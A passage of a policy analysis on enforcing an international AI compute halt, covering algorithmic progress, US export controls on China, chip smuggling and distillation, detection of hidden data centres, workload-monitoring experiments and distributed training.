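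Forethought argues that the case for banning research is weaker under a low, fixed compute cap than under a rising one. A low, fixed cap, such as the one Scher and colleagues want, lasts longer because most gains that depend on scale stay out of reach. *AI 2040* would instead raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Larger budgets make better methods easier to identify, and even a crude version of one may beat the old approach. This reasoning is persuasive for pre-training. Forethought expects a similar pattern for post-training but has no conclusive evidence.

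### Gains that a training limit misses

Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique often improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It also cites estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase would. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study finds that every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that the frontier moved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

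Part of that gain is offset because a reasoning model needs much more computation each time someone uses it. Scores typically rise by a fixed amount each time this computation is multiplied by some factor. If one step up takes ten times the computation, three steps take a thousand times as much, and a small cluster soon reaches its limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that running models with dangerous amounts of computation may therefore be feasible only on large clusters, which a regime would already be monitoring.

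That protection weakens as models become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, which let a small cluster do more each year with the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Test scores may overstate the small models' abilities, and their developers had large clusters and strong models to learn from. If development stopped at today's frontier, both kinds of model would catch up unless the regime also limited work on existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose. Running an unmodified model at home would not break a capability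 limit, but it would give a capable assistant to anyone trying to get past the limit, on hardware that inspectors could not track.

### When AI does the research

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

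Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, and Anthropic said it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Public evidence from other companies is weaker. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

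If algorithmic progress doubled in pace, so that the compute needed for a given capability halved every four months instead of every eight, the hundredfold fall would take 2.2 years instead of 4.4. METR's estimate does not establish such a doubling, because it concerns what Anthropic's models can do, which also improves as the company adds compute.

Under a halt, AI systems that can do research would be plentiful but chips for experiments would be scarce, so the pace of progress would depend heavily on whether research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI companies. In its main model, extra research labour substitutes easily for compute, but when the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour is almost useless without more compute. The available data are not enough to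 determine which version is right. If labour does substitute easily, regulators who let people keep running today's models would have to expect rapid progress on small clusters. If it doesn't, limits on chips would slow both human and AI researchers.

Once a model can automate research, inspectors also have to look for much smaller clusters. A frontier model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train needs only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window*, and its weights fit on an ordinary hard drive.

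## What export controls on China have shown about denying access

A limit on chips works only if states can keep chips away from people who want them. The closest thing to a test of this began in October 2022, when the United States started requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. This is a hard test because China has money, engineers and its own chip industry, and its government never agreed to the limits.

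### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, first set its chip controls by how fast chips compute and how fast they exchange data with each other. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia redesigned its chips after each rule. Nvidia first kept the computing speed of its A100 and H100 chips, slowed their connections, and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those a year later, and Nvidia released the H20, which has about 15% of the computing speed of its best chip but very fast memory. The H20 is poor for training models but arguably better than the H100 for running them.

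By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers have legally acquired about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign firms. About 86% of that came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to comply with the rules. Any regime that defines a controlled chip by its specifications would give manufacturers the same incentive to design chips that fall outside the definition.

| Date | Change in American rules | What followed |
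|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits on computing speed | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese firms drew on stockpiles |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The next administration declined to enforce it |
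| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington relented in July, then Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese firms | Comment period open until January 2027 |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest any government has come to rationing AI chips worldwide. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where the chips could run and how their owners had to secure them. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule failed for lack of political support before anyone could see whether it would have kept chips from China.

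Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have contracts lasting five to seven years. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule against such deals, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on shipping chips.

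According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need one too, unless they belong to an American company.

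"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That may be low enough to protect an American lead, but 760 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap Scher and colleagues propose, in about 38 days. The same rule removed the export control on model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced.

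### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

The United States could not cut off China's supply of chipmaking equipment on its own, because the Dutch firm ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make much of it. The Dutch government has refused to license sales of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding that went further. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced export licensing rules that did not single out China. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch rules took effect in September and covered more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines.

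Washington had legal leverage as well as arguments. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims control over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and ASML's machines depend on American parts. When BIS extended this claim to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls.

A few supplier countries were able to agree to deny equipment to a large customer, at real cost to their own companies. But almost a year passed between the first American controls and the Dutch ones, and Chinese factories could keep buying in the meantime. A treaty that restricted supply in stages would likewise encourage buyers to stock up before the later restrictions took effect.

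### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had produced.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
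| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That is about 14% of the world's supply, or 9% without the rented chips. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China are close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen the first figure, worked backwards from the computing needed to train and serve China's models and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement supports the estimate, but the second analyst concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

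Smuggling is particularly hard to measure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines estimates of how many chips left legal supply chains and how many were on sale in China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

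Chinese trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

A government trying to keep a lead may be able to tolerate an error of a million chips in its estimate of a rival's stock, but the same error would be disastrous for a restriction regime. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is enough chips to fill more than 80,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each, the largest size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

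China's chips are also spread over smaller sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then calculated the site's computing capacity if it were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

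In November 2026, Huawei's Horinger data centre was about the size that the world's largest AI data centre had been in August 2024, so by this measure China was a little over two years behind. The gap is growing, because the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while its *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

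### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

The equipment controls explain part of this. SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy the best lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last through 2030.

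Memory is a tighter limit for now. Before the American controls of December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so it has delayed the full effect of the controls by about two years. Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while 750,000 use slower memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

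Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China. For now, that helps a regime, because a state outside the agreement could not easily buy chips from Huawei. The shortage may not last. If Chinese memory makers expand as fast as Epoch AI thinks possible, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, several times the total that ChinaTalk estimated China had.

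Chinese developers can also do less with these chips than their raw speed suggests, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that, in December 2026, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips have also begun to power some training runs.

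### Learning from American models

Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's and China's largest data centres are about two years behind America's, yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023. Efficient methods partly explain why the models are closer than the hardware, and Gan's model suggests that imitation does too. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a country with a sixth of its rival's compute does its own research about 40% as fast, so it can avoid falling further behind only by learning from the leader.

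In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, that is, training their models on billions of words and word fragments taken from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

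The advisory offers little public evidence for how much distillation mattered. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but most of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months after the first versions of both. DeepSeek could have used those models only for later updates, so they cannot explain the results that made it famous in January 2025.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

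*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

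One American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published an experiment that could settle how much distillation contributed, such as training the same model with and without outputs from American models.

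American companies have since made their models harder to distil, which provides a rough test of whether distillation mattered. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. These accounts all come from anonymous sources, and the companies would have reason to blame American policy for delays of their own making. Still, the accounts suggest that distillation and rented chips both mattered.

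Z.AI also adapted. That same month it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let the model match others three to four times its size.

Under a halt, with nobody building stronger models, distillation would bring followers up to the existing frontier but not past it. That would still put many more developers at the frontier, where a breakout would start.

### A compute gap or a push towards self-sufficiency?

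The numbers suggest that export controls opened a large gap in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, argues that Huawei has almost no chance of closing it soon, and argues against lifting the controls. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so the sale would also more than double the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China already has. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* draws on company visits and reports that a lack of computing power is holding back Chinese AI firms, including Moonshot.

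The rival view is that controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells these chips, and Epoch AI's figures for its output do not support the claim. But controls could plausibly help Huawei improve its products. Epoch AI describes how they push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes faults in the company's software, and fixing those faults makes the chips more useful to the next customer. Nvidia improved its own software in much this way. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, observed that Chinese companies had found ways to serve models with fewer chips, although DeepSeek still relied mostly on Western hardware at the time and its use of Huawei's chips had delayed its next model.

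Both effects can be real, since a shortage makes substitution worthwhile. So far the shortage has been much the larger effect. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. But for a regime meant to last decades, it matters more which effect grows. The controls have given China's chipmakers customers they might otherwise have lacked, and most of the benefit to China will come after 2030.

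### Why the trial is an imperfect guide

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. It had been trying to build a chip industry for years before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. Beijing also caused part of the shortage itself by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025.

The rules changed too often to show what strict, stable ones could do. Chinese firms could buy A800s and H800s for a year and H20s until April 2025, and they could rent almost any chip until November 2026. On ChinaTalk's figures, legal purchases and rentals supplied more than half of China's total computing power. Banning those purchases and rentals in 2022 would have cut that total considerably, although smuggling might then have grown to replace some of the loss.

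Export controls differ from a treaty mainly in that China never agreed to stop. Selling smuggled chips is not a crime there, and no foreign inspector can enter a Chinese data centre to count them. If China joined an agreement, it would police its own market and open its sites to inspectors, so denial should work better than it has under export controls. American companies also kept building stronger models throughout, which gave Chinese developers something to copy and smugglers better chips to move. A worldwide halt would remove much of both advantages.

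In other respects a treaty would be harder. The United States loosened its controls several times under pressure from industry and allies, even though it was restricting a rival while American companies grew richer from AI. Under a treaty, the supplier countries would have to accept the same limits themselves and keep them for much longer than four years.

### Slowing a rival and stopping one

A developer that stays seven months behind the leader crosses every threshold seven months later. If export controls stretched that lag to two years, they would be a great success at preserving the leader's advantage. But they would not keep everyone below a threshold, because the follower would still cross it two years after the leader.

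A lower cap on training compute would require denying a country more chips. At the 40% of rated speed assumed in earlier examples, a country would need about 79,000 linked H100-equivalents to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run, Aguirre's limit, within a year. China has about 23 times that many, and Horinger alone has slightly more than enough on paper. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would take only 79. To keep a state with China's resources below that number, export controls alone would have to limit it to about 1/23,000 of the chips now in China.

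The comparison is rough because Huawei's chips probably run at less than 40% of their rated speed. At 20%, a run would need twice as many chips, which makes some difference at the higher cap and almost none at the lower one. Horinger would then take 17 hours to finish the smaller run instead of nine.

Denial would be more effective against countries without a chip industry, most of which own few advanced chips. Against a country with a chip industry, it can still lengthen the response window. The controls on lithography and memory have lengthened it most, because China has found no quick replacement for either. But a state that already holds a million chips has enough for a forbidden run under either cap, and export controls neither remove those chips nor reveal what they are computing.

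## Could hidden computing and banned research be found?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute threshold falls, while inspectors could still watch known chips and track new ones. Inspectors watch each known chip separately, so the number of chips a forbidden run needs matters little. If they stop trusting their instruments, they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from a few factories, and governments could halt production as a last resort. A lower threshold makes this work more expensive, and in Gan's model high monitoring costs can end an agreement. However, there is no obvious cluster size at which the work becomes impossible.

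A smaller hidden site, by contrast, looks more like an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings of its size. Governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, as long as they tracked every chip made afterwards. Any chips that stayed hidden would wear out slowly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures among 16,384 chips in 54 days. At that rate, a chip would average almost six years between failures, and not every failure destroys the chip.

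### Finding data centres

Epoch AI runs a public search for large AI data centres. Its researchers look for candidates in the news and in satellite images, then use permits and company documents to work out the details, according to its *Methodology*. The search had found sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

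It is easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

In satellite images, data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test in which an image-recognition program found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They therefore treat about 10 MW as the limit of reliable detection. That figure comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide.

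A 10 MW site can power about 10,000 H100s. If each delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, the site performs 4×10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Power | H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 7 hours | 6×10²⁶ |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 3 days | 6×10²⁵ |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 29 days | 6×10²⁴ |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 9.5 months | 6×10²³ |

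A site at the edge of reliable detection could therefore break Scher and colleagues' proposed limit in three days. In six months, it could match the training compute of GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Satellite images alone are not enough to enforce a limit that low. They are more useful for Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would need eight years to reach.

That advantage will shrink as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* estimates 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 MW, close to the ratio used here. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 hours and 10²⁷ in three and a half years.

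The Marin project, which publishes its progress live, shows how small a forbidden run could be. In August 2026, it began training a model on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 23 billion of the model's weights active at a time (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems and will take about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP over three months. By Rahman's figures for that hardware, the 11 systems are as fast as about 1,800 H100s, so they would probably draw less than 2 MW. The draft treaty would make this run illegal, but its cluster is less than a fifth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

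Searching for still smaller sites means checking many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every site above 10 MW. A 0.1 MW site would also be hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

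*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centres. Chips come through a narrow supply chain, and a regime can count them wherever they are. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They would need permission to enter the sites but no new technology.

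The lower the training cap, the more complete the count of chips has to be. In a year, 79 chips as fast as an H100 can finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. If the world had 20.2 million such chips and one violator held all the missing ones, inspectors would have to account for 99.9996% of the total to keep the violator below 79. Under Aguirre's cap, accounting for 99.6% would be enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that two governments could find 98.5%, which would leave about 300,000 chips missing, too many for either cap. In practice, a less complete count might be enough because the missing chips would probably have many owners, but a government that planned to cheat would gather its hidden chips on purpose.

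Barnett expects governments to find new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. Smuggled chips often have no sales records, and a government that saw a ban coming could stockpile chips. Some chips may also be in military data centres, and a state with nothing to hide there might still refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. Scher and Thiergart's accounting is therefore limited by the access that governments grant.

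Chips could in principle report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each one. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but they would have to trust that nobody had extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Rahman notes that current chips lack this feature and that it could not be added to many of them later, so it would do little to help find hardware that is already hidden.

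### Tests of monitoring at known sites

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell training from ordinary use. Researchers tested three ways of doing this in 2026.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights. They then disguised training in four ways. Under three of the disguises, the software caught at least 99% of the training, even though it had not been prepared for the disguise being tested. The fourth lowered detection to between 48% and 88%, but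 adding a second test raised it to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training from readings that chips already report, such as their power use. The method adds no overhead and reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, although one disguise reduced detection to 43%. But inspectors must trust readings that pass through the operator's software, which Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe does not require.

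Both methods depend on examples of forbidden work, so they can miss work disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

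This is the best result so far, but it depends on the initial recording. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. When the recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would need close control of the recording session. Kimpson used a small model on one chip and did not test an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it. MIRI had warned in March 2026 that indirect measurements would be hard to defend against a determined operator, and none of these experiments rules out that problem.

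If every chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A large training run occupies many chips at once, so inspectors could choose to respond only when many alarms occurred at the same time. This approach would need to be tested on whole clusters.

### Methods that are still designs

Measuring current can show that a chip is training, but not what it is training or for how long. A regime that allows some training would have to check the operator's records, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors confirm enough of it to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours could not be enough for a forbidden run.

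One way to confirm an entry is to repeat the declared work and see whether the results match. Neither side would want the other to see its data and code, so the work would have to be rerun in a data centre that both trusted. Governments would first have to build one, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would make the records harder to falsify. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data passing through. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors would keep only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later pick a fingerprint at random and require the operator to submit the matching data for checking at a secure facility.

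If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a thousandth of a year's computing is about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors would need 32,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting a tenth of that amount. The number of checks is therefore manageable even under a low cap. Repeating each piece of work exactly is harder, because AI chips do not always produce identical results.

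Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume that inspectors already guard the building, and they leave secret data centres out of scope. An article on LessWrong about Cankaya's wider plan, *If you can't trust then verify*, stresses that many parts need extensive work.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links and external links that are fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for ordinary training. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that slow links may do less to limit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of running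 the model, so it needs much less communication than pre-training does.

Secure processors like those Aarne and Petrie propose adding to AI chips also need development. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable state during design or manufacture.

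| Method | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | Needs access to every site |
| External measurement of current | Tested on one chip | No test on whole clusters or against an operator who adapts |
| Chips' own readings | Tested on nine types of chip | Operator could falsify the readings |
| Fingerprinting network traffic | Design | Nobody has built the device |
| Repeating declared work | Design | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
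| Secure processors | Design | Needs protection against tampering by states |

### Using people in place of technology

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could verify an agreement. Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), found that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, though some would take major investment. Both conclusions can be true if governments grant enough access, because on-site inspectors can do some of the checks that would otherwise require instruments that don't exist yet.

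Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, go furthest, proposing that the United States and China send human auditors into each other's AI companies. Auditors would have many records to review, because most of these companies already save logs of their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes. But they would also see a great deal of commercially and militarily sensitive work. Milder measures are possible for locating chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which a remote auditor tells the guide where to point the camera, and rates them as relatively well established but relatively invasive.

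Inspectors are more likely to catch a violation if they combine several methods. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that a secret violator has to evade every check, and inspectors can keep adding more. Five independent checks, each with a 40% chance of catching a violation, would together have a 92% chance. But that figure holds only if the checks are independent, and instruments in a declared data centre can't detect activity at an undeclared site.

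States could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would end the economic benefits of running existing models. If its members were willing to give up those benefits, a regime could control known chips without any of the unfinished technology.

### Training across many small sites

Limits on cluster size rest on the assumption that a large training run needs its chips close together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then share a compressed summary of what changed, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

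*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind. Participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens. By Rahman's count, this took 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, roughly equal to 18 H100s, which is just above the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

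Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. On a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Meta's model 84.3%. The two models used different data and training methods, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of spreading out the work. An earlier attempt to spread out training, using a model with 40 billion weights, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

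Large companies are interested in these methods for ordinary business reasons, such as keeping a run going when one site fails. Google researchers developed one, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard et al., 2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, and the model matched the quality of one trained at a single site.

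Rahman used results like these to model larger runs. With a connection of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American household's download speed, spreading a 10²⁵ FLOP run over many small sites would cost about three times as much as running it in one place. One year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would offset that extra cost. Efficiency drops steeply for runs above that size, but these estimates are uncertain because the underlying experiments used at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman also assumes, in violators' favor, that they never run out of good training data.

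These results weaken any rule that defines a controlled site only by its computing speed, including the 16-chip rule in the draft treaty. Several clusters, each too small to require registration, could together exceed the training limit. Rahman proposes that states also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. A violator would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more. Rahman says cheating would still be possible, but expensive.

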